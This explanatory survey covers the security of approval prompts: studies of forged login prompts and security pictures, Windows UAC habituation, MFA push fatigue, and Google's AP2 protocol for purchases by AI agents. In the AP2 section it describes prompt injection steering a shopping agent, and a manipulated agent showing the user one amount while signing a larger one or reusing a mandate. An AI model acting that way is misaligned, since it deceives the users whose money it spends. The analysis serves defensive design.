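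Some transactions are harder to display because they run a program on the blockchain, which may exchange currencies or let someone else spend the owner's funds, rather than just send money to an address. If the wallet can't decode the instruction, it shows a hash or a long string of raw data. This happened in the 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, when managers approved a transaction whose effect their wallets did not show. The same problem arises when people use a wallet to approve an AI agent's actions. The owner could compare the hash with one calculated on a separate, uncompromised computer, but that requires a second trusted device and shows only that the two data sets match. To learn what the transaction will do, the owner needs a wallet that can translate the program's instructions into readable text, and someone has to write and check that translation for each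 program.

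## Can people tell a genuine security prompt from a forged one?

Coloured window borders, indicator lights and secret pictures protect people only if they notice when the genuine sign is missing. Researchers have tested this, mostly by trying to trick people into giving up a password.

### Removing the signs one by one

In the 2000s, some banks let customers choose a picture that the website showed above the password field at every login. The banks told customers not to enter their password if the picture was missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of one such bank around Harvard University and asked them to look up harmless account details, such as whether the date of the last statement was odd or even. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 of them were also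 told that the doctor cared about password security.

In each of the last three tasks, a program on the laptop made the connection look less safe, although it remained secure. First it removed "https" and the lock icon from the browser. Then it replaced the customer's picture with a notice, in which "maintenance" was misspelled, that the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally it showed a full-page browser warning that advised closing the site. The table shows how many participants entered the password anyway. The totals fall because the researchers excluded people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

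| Change | Own account | Playing a role | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "https" or lock icon | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 | 63 of 63 |
| Picture replaced by a notice | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 57 |

The lock icon was in a part of the browser window that web pages do not control, so the study also tested a reserved screen area. The missing icon did not lead anyone to withhold a password.

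The warning page worked better, perhaps because it added a visible signal rather than removing one. The experiment cannot prove this, since everyone saw the changes in the same order and may have become suspicious by the third. *You've Been Warned*, a 2008 laboratory study of sixty people, had a similar result. When simulated phishing messages led to warnings that interrupted participants, 79% heeded them, but only one person heeded a warning that did not interrupt. However, a browser can warn only about attacks it detects, so a forged prompt that it misses will appear without a warning.

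The picture may also have made some people less careful. One participant reported ignoring the browser's warning because the correct picture appeared. Banks had encouraged this by telling customers that the picture meant it was safe to log in. But an attacker who relays messages between the customer and the bank can obtain and display the genuine picture.

### Password windows drawn by a web page

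Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues forged operating system password prompts in *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (2012). They paid 504 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, where they claimed that the site needed software from Microsoft or Apple and displayed a copy of the operating system's password window inside the web page.

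The researchers could not legally test the passwords that people typed, so they asked afterwards whether each password was genuine. They then asked anyone who said no for permission to send the password to the research team, which gave people who had lied a reason to admit it. Of the 142 participants who typed something, 95 said it was their real password.

Of 192 people shown a copy of the Windows prompt for administrator approval, 57 (30%) entered a real password, as did 17 of 93 (18%) shown a copy of a plainer Windows login prompt. On Macs, 12 of 193 people (6%) entered a real password, but the researchers had put more effort into the Windows forgeries and warned against concluding that Mac users were safer. When they repeated the test of the administrator prompt with 199 new participants, 41 (21%) did.

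Windows dims the rest of the screen when it shows the genuine administrator prompt. The forgery did not, because a web page can dim only its own area. Even so, participants who saw it were significantly less likely to suspect theft than those who saw the plainer prompt, which Windows shows without dimming. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore doubt that dimming is an effective sign that a prompt is genuine, although they did not test a dimmed version for comparison.

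Participants who recognised the forgery often relied on details or on what they remembered about the computer. Some Mac users noticed that the window was not centred or that the username was missing. One used a Mac feature that shows all open windows and saw that the prompt existed only inside the browser. A Windows user remembered that installing the same software had not required a password before. An attacker could correct several of these flaws in the forgery.

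Some people who withheld their password had not recognised the forgery. Of the 356 people who gave reasons for not entering one, 180 said they did not know which password the window wanted. In the repeated experiment, only 63 of the 199 participants reported suspecting that the window was trying to steal their password. Another 95 refused for other reasons, such as not wanting new software.

### A secure mode that the user starts

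Secure attention keys depend on users remembering to press them. Libonati, McCune and Reiter tested a related method, called Bumpy, in *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism* (2011). The user types @@ before a password, and an isolated program on the PC encrypts the keystrokes before the operating system can read them. A separate device beeps and displays the website that will receive the password.

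For about four months, 85 students used one of four versions of this method, or an ordinary login, to reach a course website. Only one of them was majoring in computer science. The versions worked as follows:

- **Standard:** type @@ and check the website's name on the device.
- **Code:** type @@, then copy a two-digit code from the device.
- **Site-specific:** type a sequence chosen for that site, such as @unc@. This version has no device.
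- **Double-click:** double-click the password field, which turns green, and check the device.

Participants could win up to $150, and lost part of it if they exposed their password. After six weeks of practice, the website began simulating malware. In some logins the malware only recorded unprotected typing, and in others it also used a trick, such as pretending the device was not responding. After another 26 days, the website started explaining participants' mistakes to them whenever they exposed part of their password. The table gives the average share of the password that participants exposed per login.

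| Version | Time to log in | Recording only | With a trick | With a trick, after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.2 seconds | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Code | 11.5 seconds | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| Site-specific | 6.3 seconds | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| Double-click | 8.6 seconds | 3% | 41% | 18% |
| Ordinary login | 4.4 seconds | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The method clearly protected people against malware that only recorded their typing. An ordinary login would have exposed the whole password every time, so people can learn the habit of typing a short sequence first.

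The tricks were more successful. In one, the malware put the sequence into the password field in advance, so participants would think they had already typed it. Participants using the site-specific version exposed 53% of their password on average, compared with 5% for the standard version and 6% for the code version. Libonati and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because participants with a device expected it to react before they typed a password.

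In another trick, more relevant to confirming payments, the malware tried to send the password to Duke University, a sports rival of the students' own university, and the device correctly displayed Duke's name and logo. Participants still exposed 25% of their password with the standard version, 43% with the code version and 66% with the double-click version. The groups had no more than 19 members and the results varied widely, so the ranking is unreliable, but the correct display evidently did not stop everyone. Copying a code made people look at the device, but they could copy it without reading the website's name. A customer approving a payment on a card reader could similarly overlook a wrong account number.

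Warnings after each mistake helped some groups, but the improvement was not always statistically significant, and a few participants did worse afterwards. Libonati and colleagues suggest making people repeat the login correctly. They did not require this in their study because they feared annoying students who needed the course materials.

The experiment simulated the separate device with a small window on the same screen, which participants had to open. A real device might be easier to notice, or people might be more likely to leave it unused. Participants also knew that the website would simulate attacks, and they only had to reload the page if they suspected one.

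### Secret pictures on phones

A phone app can also display a secret picture that the operating system prevents other apps from reading. Marforio, Masti and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms*, using an app for a fictional bank. Participants installed it on their own phones and used it for three simple tasks on the first three days. On the seventh day, when they had to transfer $100, the app displayed a forged login screen. Of the 221 people who completed all the tasks, 56 had no picture and the rest had chosen one.

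| What the forged screen showed | Participants who withheld their password |
|---|---|
| A copy of the usual screen, for users without a picture | 0 of 56 |
| No picture | 30 of 55 |
| A different picture from the user's own gallery | 23 of 56 |
| A notice that the picture was unavailable for maintenance | 29 of 54 |

Of the 165 people with a picture, 82 detected the attack, while nobody without one did. The differences between the three forgeries were not statistically significant. The detection rate was much higher than in the Harvard study, where a similar notice stopped 2 of 60 people. Marforio and colleagues suggest that a picture is easier to notice on a phone because there is less else on the screen. Their participants had also read that they should not log in without the picture only a week earlier, which probably helped.

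Noticing the missing picture did not always stop people from logging in. In a questionnaire afterwards, 54% of those with a picture said they had noticed something unusual, but about a third of these had still logged in. One explained, "I thought it was a temporary bug". Others said they had nothing to lose in a test, so people might be more careful with a real bank account.

A picture also protects less if malware is already on the phone when the user chooses it, because a forged app could ask for the picture and display it later. Marforio and colleagues designed a setup procedure to prevent this. The bank posts the user a PIN, and the user presses the home button twice to open a trusted program and types in the PIN. The program checks with the bank that the installed app is genuine, then passes the PIN to the app. The user chooses a picture only if the app displays the same PIN. This procedure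 again depends on a secure attention key and on the user checking the screen, but only once.

### Do the results apply outside the experiments?

The most common objection to the Harvard study is that it took place in a university building, with participants who were mostly students. Lee and Bauer summarise the criticisms in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. Participants may have been eager to finish their tasks or have trusted the researchers. Three people refused to sign the consent form, and five others said they had forgotten their login details, possibly as an excuse to protect their accounts. Even if all eight had joined the group using their own accounts and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33 people (70%) would still have entered their passwords.

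Lee and Bauer addressed several of these criticisms with their own experiment. They recruited 482 people on Mechanical Turk, who used a realistic website for a fictional bank from their own computers over several days and could keep the money in their accounts. At the last login, a maintenance image replaced the secret picture, and 73% entered their password anyway. Paying people more or drawing their attention to security made no measurable difference. Fewer people logged in without the picture if it had previously blinked. Making people click on the picture before each login made it more noticeable but did not necessarily help.

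This last result conflicts with an explanation that Amir Herzberg and Ronen Margulies gave for their own, more favourable findings. In their study, computer science students logged in to a coursework submission system by clicking on a picture, and detected about 60% of the forgeries. But the students received bonus points for detecting attacks, an incentive that ordinary customers don't have, and the researchers excluded the 26% who did not cooperate. Lee and Bauer consider these differences in method a possible reason for the higher rate.

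Playing a role also changes behaviour. In the Harvard study, people using their own accounts were significantly more careful than the role players as a whole, but not significantly more careful than the role players who received no extra security instructions. Experiments with fictional accounts may therefore underestimate people's caution. Schechter and colleagues note that being observed can make participants more careful than usual, because they may guess that the study is about security.

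Deceptive tasks avoid that problem, but participants may think that a university would not send them to a dangerous website. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite data from criminals' servers showing that about 5% of the computers that displayed a fake virus scan went on to install the criminals' software. The figure in their repeated experiment was 21%, but the two attacks asked people to do different things. They also point out that a criminal could offer a better reason to enter a password than a game. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how many people a real attack would fool. Comparisons between groups in the same experiment, such as phone users with and without a secret picture, are more reliable.

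The Harvard participants used Internet Explorer 6, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues imitated Windows Vista and Windows 7. Modern browsers and phones look different, so the exact rates may no longer apply. Forgery has also become easier. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues built their windows by hand and made small mistakes, such as writing "Username" where Windows has "User name". An attacker could now have an AI model copy a window and correct such details. None of these experiments tested AI-made forgeries.

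They also did not test a light outside the display, such as those on the Fidelius dongles. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues mention an LED as a possible sign of a trusted path, but consider dedicated hardware for entering passwords too expensive and impractical for most devices.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining two signs. The user would press a secure attention key, and the operating system would then display a secret picture. People who expected the picture would have a reason to press the key, and anyone who doubted a prompt could press it to see whether the picture appeared. The researchers did not test this, and they argue that short experiments cannot show whether such a routine would work, because people learn to rely on it only after long use. They also want operating systems to forbid programs from collecting the computer's password outside the trusted path, because as long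 as genuine programs such as Microsoft Outlook ask for it in ordinary windows, a forged window that does the same will not seem unusual.

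## Do protected prompts stop people from approving by habit?

Even when malware can't forge a prompt or press its buttons, a user can approve the wrong thing. This problem affects two widely used systems, the Windows request for administrator approval and the phone notification that asks an employee to approve a login.

### Two sets of rights on one account

An administrator account can install software, switch off the firewall and change any setting. On older versions of Windows, every program that an administrator started received the same rights, including malware. Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC) to separate ordinary rights from elevated ones. Fathi, in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core operating system, explains the mechanism:

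1. When an administrator logs in, Windows creates two tokens, which are records of what a program may do. One carries ordinary rights and the other full rights.
2. Programs that the user starts normally run with the ordinary token.
3. When a program needs more, for example to install software, Windows switches the display to the "secure desktop" and asks for approval there.
4. If the user clicks "yes", the program runs with the full token. A user without an administrator account has to enter an administrator's password or other credentials instead.

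The secure desktop uses the same separation that protects the Windows login screen. Other programs keep their windows on the application desktop, and Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes the prompt's background as a grey snapshot of that desktop. Malware with ordinary rights therefore cannot draw over the prompt, change its wording or click "yes". A web page can still show an imitation, but clicking it does not give any program elevated rights.

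The prompt names a program but not the change the program will make. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, points out that what the prompt shows does not necessarily match the operation that follows. A user might approve a familiar program that malware has set up to do something else.

### What users did with the prompt

Microsoft collected usage data from customers who had agreed to share it. Fathi compares the first months of Vista with the period after its first service pack:

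| Measure | Early Vista | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of prompts fell because software companies rewrote programs that had requested administrator rights unnecessarily. Windows itself still caused about 40% of all prompts. People did not become more selective as prompts became rarer, and Fathi worried that they were responding out of habit.

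A high approval rate alone cannot prove that people approve prompts by habit. Most prompts appear because the user has just started an installation or opened a settings page, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in a thousand came from malware, the ideal approval rate would be 99.9%. Better evidence of inattention comes from a Microsoft laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt. Some did not remember seeing one.

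Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov studied the same problem in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010). All 45 of their participants used an administrator account, and 91% did not know the benefits of an account with fewer rights. The researchers concluded that 69% did not use UAC correctly. These people were badly prepared to decide whether to approve a protected prompt.

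### Removing prompts, and what malware gained

Microsoft responded in Windows 7 by making the prompts clearer and less frequent. In its tests of new designs, 83% of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared, compared with 13% before. According to Computerworld, Microsoft expected users to see 29% fewer prompts.

It reached the lower number in two ways. One was to let people do harmless things without elevated rights. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists installing updates from Windows Update, pairing Bluetooth devices and resetting the network adapter. This is a clear improvement because malware gains little from, for example, pairing a headset.

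The other way was "auto-elevation", which gives selected Microsoft programs administrator rights without asking the user. Malware could sometimes misuse these programs to get the same rights silently. Users can set Windows to prompt every time, but few change the default. Google Project Zero reports that UACMe, a public collection of ways around UAC, lists 81 techniques. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but malware regularly uses known ones.

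Microsoft could leave such holes open because it does not treat UAC as a security boundary, a barrier whose failures it promises to fix. Google Project Zero traces this position to UAC's design, in which ordinary and elevated programs belong to the same user account and share its files and settings, so one can influence the other. Microsoft downgraded UAC to a "security feature" soon after its release, and fixing ways around it stopped being a priority.

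UAC can fail in two ways. Sometimes malware gains full rights without any prompt, and sometimes the prompt works as designed but the user approves the malware. Better prompts can help only with the second kind of failure.

### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

Several experiments have measured habituation directly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) used a scanner to measure participants' brain activity as they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with each repetition. It dropped less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance every time.

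A single session cannot show whether attention returns after a break. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, each four times, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth.

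Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Attention declined more slowly with warnings that changed, but it did not recover more between days.

People don't normally view 260 images a day in a scanner, so the researchers ran a second experiment on behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. The researchers told the students that the store had no connection with the research team.

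Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions prohibited four permissions, including deleting the user's photos and recording sound at any time. Students had to pass a short quiz on the rules before starting, and they risked losing their course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested prohibited permissions. On average, they saw fewer than five warnings a day.

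| Warning design | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

These students knew the rule and had agreed to follow it, so ignorance cannot explain the decline. They may have learned that breaking it had no consequences, since the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. But that was true for both groups, and the group that saw changing warnings rejected many more risky apps, so inattention explains at least part of the decline. The study covered only students installing apps for course credit, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to changing warnings too.

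Changing the appearance of a trusted prompt could also make forgeries harder to spot. Users recognise a genuine prompt partly because it always looks the same, and if they are used to variation they might accept a forgery as one more version. Vance and colleagues did not test this. A safer way to apply their finding would be to keep the frame and the secret sign constant and vary only the layout inside. In an earlier experiment that they summarise, people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed places at random.

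### What Administrator Protection changes

Microsoft's newer design for Windows 11, Administrator Protection, deals mainly with the silent bypasses. Windows now creates a hidden administrator account with separate files and settings, runs the approved program under it instead of the user's own account, and discards the token when the program ends. According to Microsoft's documentation, users must also confirm their identity through Windows Hello, with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and auto-elevation no longer exists.

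Google Project Zero examined a preview at Microsoft's invitation and found nine ways to gain full rights silently. One was a side effect of the stricter separation. Windows looks up drive letters such as C: in a directory that belongs to the login session before it checks the shared one. The new design creates a fresh session for each approval. A program with ordinary rights could get Windows to create that session's directory with the ordinary user as its owner. It could then point C: at its own files, and the elevated program would load them. Under the old UAC, the directory already existed by the time malware could act. Microsoft fixed all nine flaws.

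The feature has had a slow start:

- **October 2025:** Microsoft included it in an optional update.
- **December 2025:** Microsoft disabled it because of a problem with application compatibility.
- **June 2026:** INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an attacker on the PC bypass it.
- **August 2026:** Microsoft began rolling it out again, switched off by default.
- **October 2026:** Huculak (2026), in *I can finally say Windows Security looks like it belongs on Windows*, described new controls for it in the Windows Security app.

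Microsoft has changed its position on whether the feature is a security boundary. Its original announcement said that the separate account made elevation a security boundary, and the documentation promised to fix any reported security bugs. The August release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary" and describe it as hardening against attacks that gain extra rights. The notes give no reason for the change. A company deciding whether to rely on the feature should go by the newer, more cautious wording.

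Administrator Protection probably makes people more likely to approve prompts by habit. SpecterOps' *Administrator Protection Review* (2025) warned that users would see more prompts because Microsoft had deliberately removed the exceptions to prompting. In replies to Brink's forum guide, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, users reported that background programs from AMD and Logitech requested elevated rights at every login. People who have to approve the same programs at every login, for example by looking into the camera, will probably learn to do so without reading the prompt.

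A PIN or fingerprint takes more effort than a click, and it prevents a passer-by from approving a request on an unlocked PC. But users can prove their identity without reading what the program will do. Administrator Protection records every approval and refusal with the program's name, so companies that switch it on could measure how selective their staff are. Microsoft advises against using the feature on PCs that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many software developers use.

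### Approving somebody else's login

Windows normally shows its prompt to the person at the keyboard. Many companies use push notifications to confirm logins, and a stranger elsewhere can trigger those. When an employee types a password, the login service sends a notification to an app on the employee's phone, with the buttons "approve" and "deny". A thief who has only the password should fail at this second step.

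But a thief who types the stolen password on their own computer can make the service send the employee a genuine request in the genuine app, without any malware on the phone. If the employee taps "approve", the service logs the thief in. If not, the thief tries again, perhaps at night. Security specialists call this push fatigue or MFA fatigue. MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, which means logging in with more than one kind of proof.

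Nothing the employee can see ties the approval to a particular login, so a request from a thief's login can look identical to one from the employee's own login in the same minute. A thief who sends a request at nine in the morning, when the employee is probably logging in, may need only one.

In September 2022 an attacker got into the ride-hailing company Uber this way. According to Uber, the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password on a criminal market after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. The attacker then gained access to other employees' accounts and to internal tools, including Google's office software and the messaging service Slack. Uber linked the attacker to the hacking group Lapsus$.

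The attacker gave security researchers a fuller account. After sending requests for more than an hour, the attacker contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posed as Uber's IT department and said the requests would stop once the contractor accepted one. If this is true, the contractor did not approve out of habit alone, because the attacker had also offered a plausible way to end the requests.

Microsoft wrote in the same month that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. The figure sounds low, but an attacker with the passwords of 1,000 employees could expect about ten of them to accept immediately. If every further request also had a 1% chance, independently of the others, the chance that one person accepts at least one of n requests would be

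P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about 5% for five requests and 18% for twenty. The assumption of independence is crude, because someone who refuses the first request may become suspicious and refuse the rest, or may tire and give in.

### Number matching, step by step

Number matching ties the approval to one particular login screen:

1. The employee types their name and password on the login page.
2. The page displays a number, for example 47.
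3. The service sends a request to the employee's phone.
4. The app asks for the number instead of offering an "approve" button.
5. The employee reads 47 on the login page and types it into the app.
6. The service compares the numbers and completes the login only if they match.

If a thief starts the login, the number appears on the thief's screen. The employee gets a request on the phone but has no number to enter, so a careless tap can't approve the login. A guess at a two-digit number is right about once in a hundred attempts. Some services instead show three numbers on the phone and let the user tap the right one. This is quicker, but a random tap is right one time in three.

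This protection fails if the thief can get the number to the employee. A caller claiming to be from the IT department can say, "To block the attack, please enter 47." Uber's attacker was already exchanging messages with the contractor and could have sent the number in one more sentence.

A phishing site can pass the number on automatically. The employee follows a link to a copy of the company's login page and types the password there. The site forwards the password to the real service, receives the number 47 and displays it on the copy. The employee enters it in the genuine app, and the service logs in the phishing site. Microsoft reported in July 2022 that one campaign using such sites had targeted more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021.

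Phones can also display the application's name and the login's approximate location. An employee in Leeds might notice a request from another country, but an attacker can choose a connection near the victim. The location also helps only if the employee reads it, and the Bumpy experiment suggested that people can copy a code without reading the text beside it.

### Enforcement and measured effects

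In October 2022 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on both problems. It urged all organisations to adopt phishing-resistant methods, such as those based on FIDO standards, and recommended number matching as an interim measure for those that could not yet do so. From 8 May 2023 Microsoft enforced number matching for push notifications in its Authenticator app, and administrators could no longer switch it off.

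There is little public evidence on whether protected prompts stop people from approving by habit. In June 2024 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, described about 15,000 push attacks on customers of the company's login product between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. In most of the successful cases the attacker sent between one and five requests, and only a small number of users received twenty or more. This suggests that a well-timed request often works better than wearing the user down with many requests, which is how these attacks are usually pictured.

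Neither Microsoft's 1% figure nor Cisco's 5% figure measures number matching. The two are also not comparable, because Microsoft's covers a first request and Cisco's covers a whole attack. A proper test would compare how many users completed attacker-triggered requests on the same service before and after it introduced number matching. A fall in push fatigue would not prove that fewer accounts were stolen, since attackers can move to relaying sites.

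### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Approval by habit | Deception by a caller | Relaying phishing site | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | Slows habituation | No protection | No protection | Malware can exploit the exceptions |
| Limit on requests | Ends a flood, but not a single well-timed request | No protection | No protection | An attacker can use up the limit and lock the user out |
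| Input delay | Prevents accidental taps | Little protection | No protection | Slows every genuine approval |
| Typing a number | Prevents blind approval | No protection | No protection | More work at each login |
| Security key or passkey | The thief cannot send a request to approve | Strong protection for the login itself | Strong protection | Users need a key and a safe way to replace it |

A limit on requests does not help with the first one, and the Cisco data suggest that the first few matter most.

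Delays and typing have some experimental support. In a 2013 study on Mechanical Turk, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues got participants used to a dialog and then changed a line of its text to something important. According to Vance and colleagues' summary, only 14% of users noticed the change immediately. Participants whose dialog temporarily blocked the risky choice and directed them to the important line were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary dialog. Google's rule that a phone must ignore input for the first second only prevents accidental presses, because one second is too short for reading.

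Security keys are the strongest remedy for logins because they do not depend on the user's judgement. The key must be connected to or near the computer that is logging in, so a thief elsewhere cannot trigger its prompt. The signature is also tied to the site's address, so a relaying site cannot use it. In August 2022 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported that three of its employees had typed their passwords into a phishing site designed to relay one-time codes. The attackers could not log in because the company required a security key. This was one incident at a company with skilled staff, but the protection did not depend on the three employees noticing the phishing.

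A key protects less if the company also accepts a weaker method. An attacker can choose push notifications on the login page if they remain available, or phone the help desk and claim to have lost the key.

This solution does not carry over to payments or software installations either, because the person has to judge content that a key does not show. For such decisions, it is better to have people type a detail that matters, as Barclays' card readers did with the payee's account number and the amount. That takes longer than copying a random number, so it is practical only if requests are rare. This is also a problem for people who have to approve a stream of actions by an AI agent.

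## What do signed mandates prove when an AI agent makes a purchase?

A payment system can let people approve a set of rules once instead of confirming every purchase. An AI agent then buys within those rules, perhaps while the user is asleep, so the shop and the bank need evidence of what the user allowed.

Ordinary payment methods don't provide that evidence, because they rely on a person being at the checkout. Dynamic linking needs an exact amount, which a user doesn't yet know when telling an agent to buy shoes once they cost less than $100. When the order arrives, the merchant can't tell whether the user wanted the shoes, the agent misunderstood the request or a malicious web page misled the agent. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, it is also unclear whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or a payment company should bear the loss.

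Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay for on a user's behalf.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. One company may take on several of them, or all five.

| Role | Task | Language model allowed? |
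|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the cart and completes the purchase | Yes, AP2 expects one |
| Merchant | Sells the goods and signs the cart | Yes |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Supplies the means of payment | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Collects the payment for the merchant | Yes |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the mandate to the user and obtains consent | No |

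AP2 bans language models from the Trusted Surface because its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in a web page or message. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a language model produced the approval screen, an injected instruction could change what the user reads there. For the same reason, deterministic code must carry out the security checks in every role, even where a model handles the conversation.

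A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate tells the credential provider, and sometimes the card network, what the agent may pay. Each can be open or closed:

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The acceptable items and merchants | One cart that the merchant has signed |
| Payment mandate | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method or date | One amount, payee and payment method for that cart |

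### With and without the user

If the user is present, only closed mandates are necessary:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent writes both mandates, each with a hash of the signed cart, and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface displays them. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface creates the signed mandates.
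4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to that cart and collects the money.

The merchant and the processor then issue signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute. This procedure extends dynamic linking from the amount and payee to the contents of the cart. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout can often replace the procedure, since the user sees the final cart there.

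If the user will be absent, they approve open mandates in advance. These contain the rules, an expiry time and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. Later the agent finds a suitable cart and signs the closed mandates itself. Let O be an open mandate, k the cart signed by the merchant and n a number that never repeats. Slightly simplified, the two signatures are

σ₁ = Sign(sk_U, O)

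σ₂ = Sign(sk_A, (H(k), H(O), n))

Here sk_U is the key used to record the user's approval and sk_A is the agent's key. A verifier accepts the purchase only if both signatures are valid, O names the agent's key and has not expired, and the purchase satisfies the rules in O. If a verifier can't evaluate a rule, it can refuse the purchase and ask the user to approve it directly.

### One pair of shoes

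In a worked sample from AP2's documentation, the open checkout mandate allows one pair of gold limited-edition shoes in women's size 9 from a shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows up to $200 for the same shop. Both expire an hour after issue. Within 20 seconds, the agent signs closed mandates for one pair at $199.

The table applies the sample's rules to that purchase and to some others:

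| Purchase | Merchant's check | Credential provider's check |
|---|---|---|
| One pair for $199 | Passes | Passes |
| One pair for $120 | Passes | Passes |
| One pair for $205 | Passes | Fails, over the limit |
| Two pairs for $95 each | Fails, wrong quantity | Passes |
| One pair in another size for $199 | Fails, wrong item | Passes |
| The same shoes from another shop for $180 | Fails, wrong merchant | Fails, wrong payee |
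| One pair for $199 after the hour is up | Fails, expired | Fails, expired |

The split protects privacy because the checkout mandate does not reveal to the merchant that the user would have paid $200. But it also leaves only the merchant to check the items. The credential provider sees a hash of the cart, so a merchant that skipped its own check could sell the user two pairs for $190. The user would then have good evidence for a dispute, but the payment would already have gone through.

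Some unwanted purchases pass every check. The sample cart includes a 30-day right of return, but AP2 has not defined a rule that lets the user require one, so a sale without returns would pass too. Developers can add new rules, but a verifier must reject any mandate containing a rule it does not recognize.

The agent could also try to make the same purchase twice within the hour. It is not allowed to reuse the open mandate unless the merchant or credential provider rejected the first attempt. But the agent is a potential attacker and can't be relied on to follow this rule, so AP2's designers want deterministic code on the agent's side to enforce it. Credential providers and payment processors may reject duplicates, but the text on double spending doesn't require them to.

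### Whose signature is it?

AP2 offers two ways to produce the signature σ₁ that stands for the user's approval.

With a user credential, the user's wallet app displays the mandate and signs it with the key of a digital credential issued by an organization other than the agent's company, such as the user's bank. Merchants and credential providers rely on the issuer to ensure that the wallet signs only after the user agrees.

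A trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent, shows the mandate in its own app and signs it with its own key. This is simpler because the user needs no credential, but every verifier has to decide which agent companies to trust. The company must also ensure that the agent can neither obtain the key nor use it without the Trusted Surface.

The shoe sample uses a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1", so its signature proves that the agent's provider vouched for the user's consent, not that the user consented. AP2 is meant to provide "non-repudiable" evidence, meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed, but here the signer is the provider. If the user disputes the purchase, the main evidence against them comes from the provider, whose agent may have made the mistake. British banks had a similar advantage in disputes over card reader codes.

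A user credential is better evidence, but the wallet still has to display what it signs. In AP2's example of a request to a wallet, the agent sends the text for the confirmation screen, a purchase of a rabbit for $150, separately from the mandates. A manipulated agent could put $150 in the display text and a larger amount in the mandate. To catch this, the wallet would have to compare the two or generate the text from the mandate, but the example includes neither step.

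AP2 expresses limits in cents, so the shoe sample gives the $200 limit as 20000, but the documentation's example for the same field shows a limit of 100.50. A Trusted Surface that misread the unit would show the user the wrong limit.

AP2's designers mention passkeys and hardware-attested keys as possible future alternatives. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes having the user sign a hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey, but other software would still control what the user sees.

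### What isolates the Trusted Surface?

AP2 defines the Trusted Surface as one without a language model, but does not specify how to protect it from other software. The surface could be a wallet, a bank's app, a browser, the phone's operating system or a deterministic part of the shopping agent's own app. AP2 does not require a separate device, a trusted execution environment (TEE) or attestation that the screen showed the mandate correctly.

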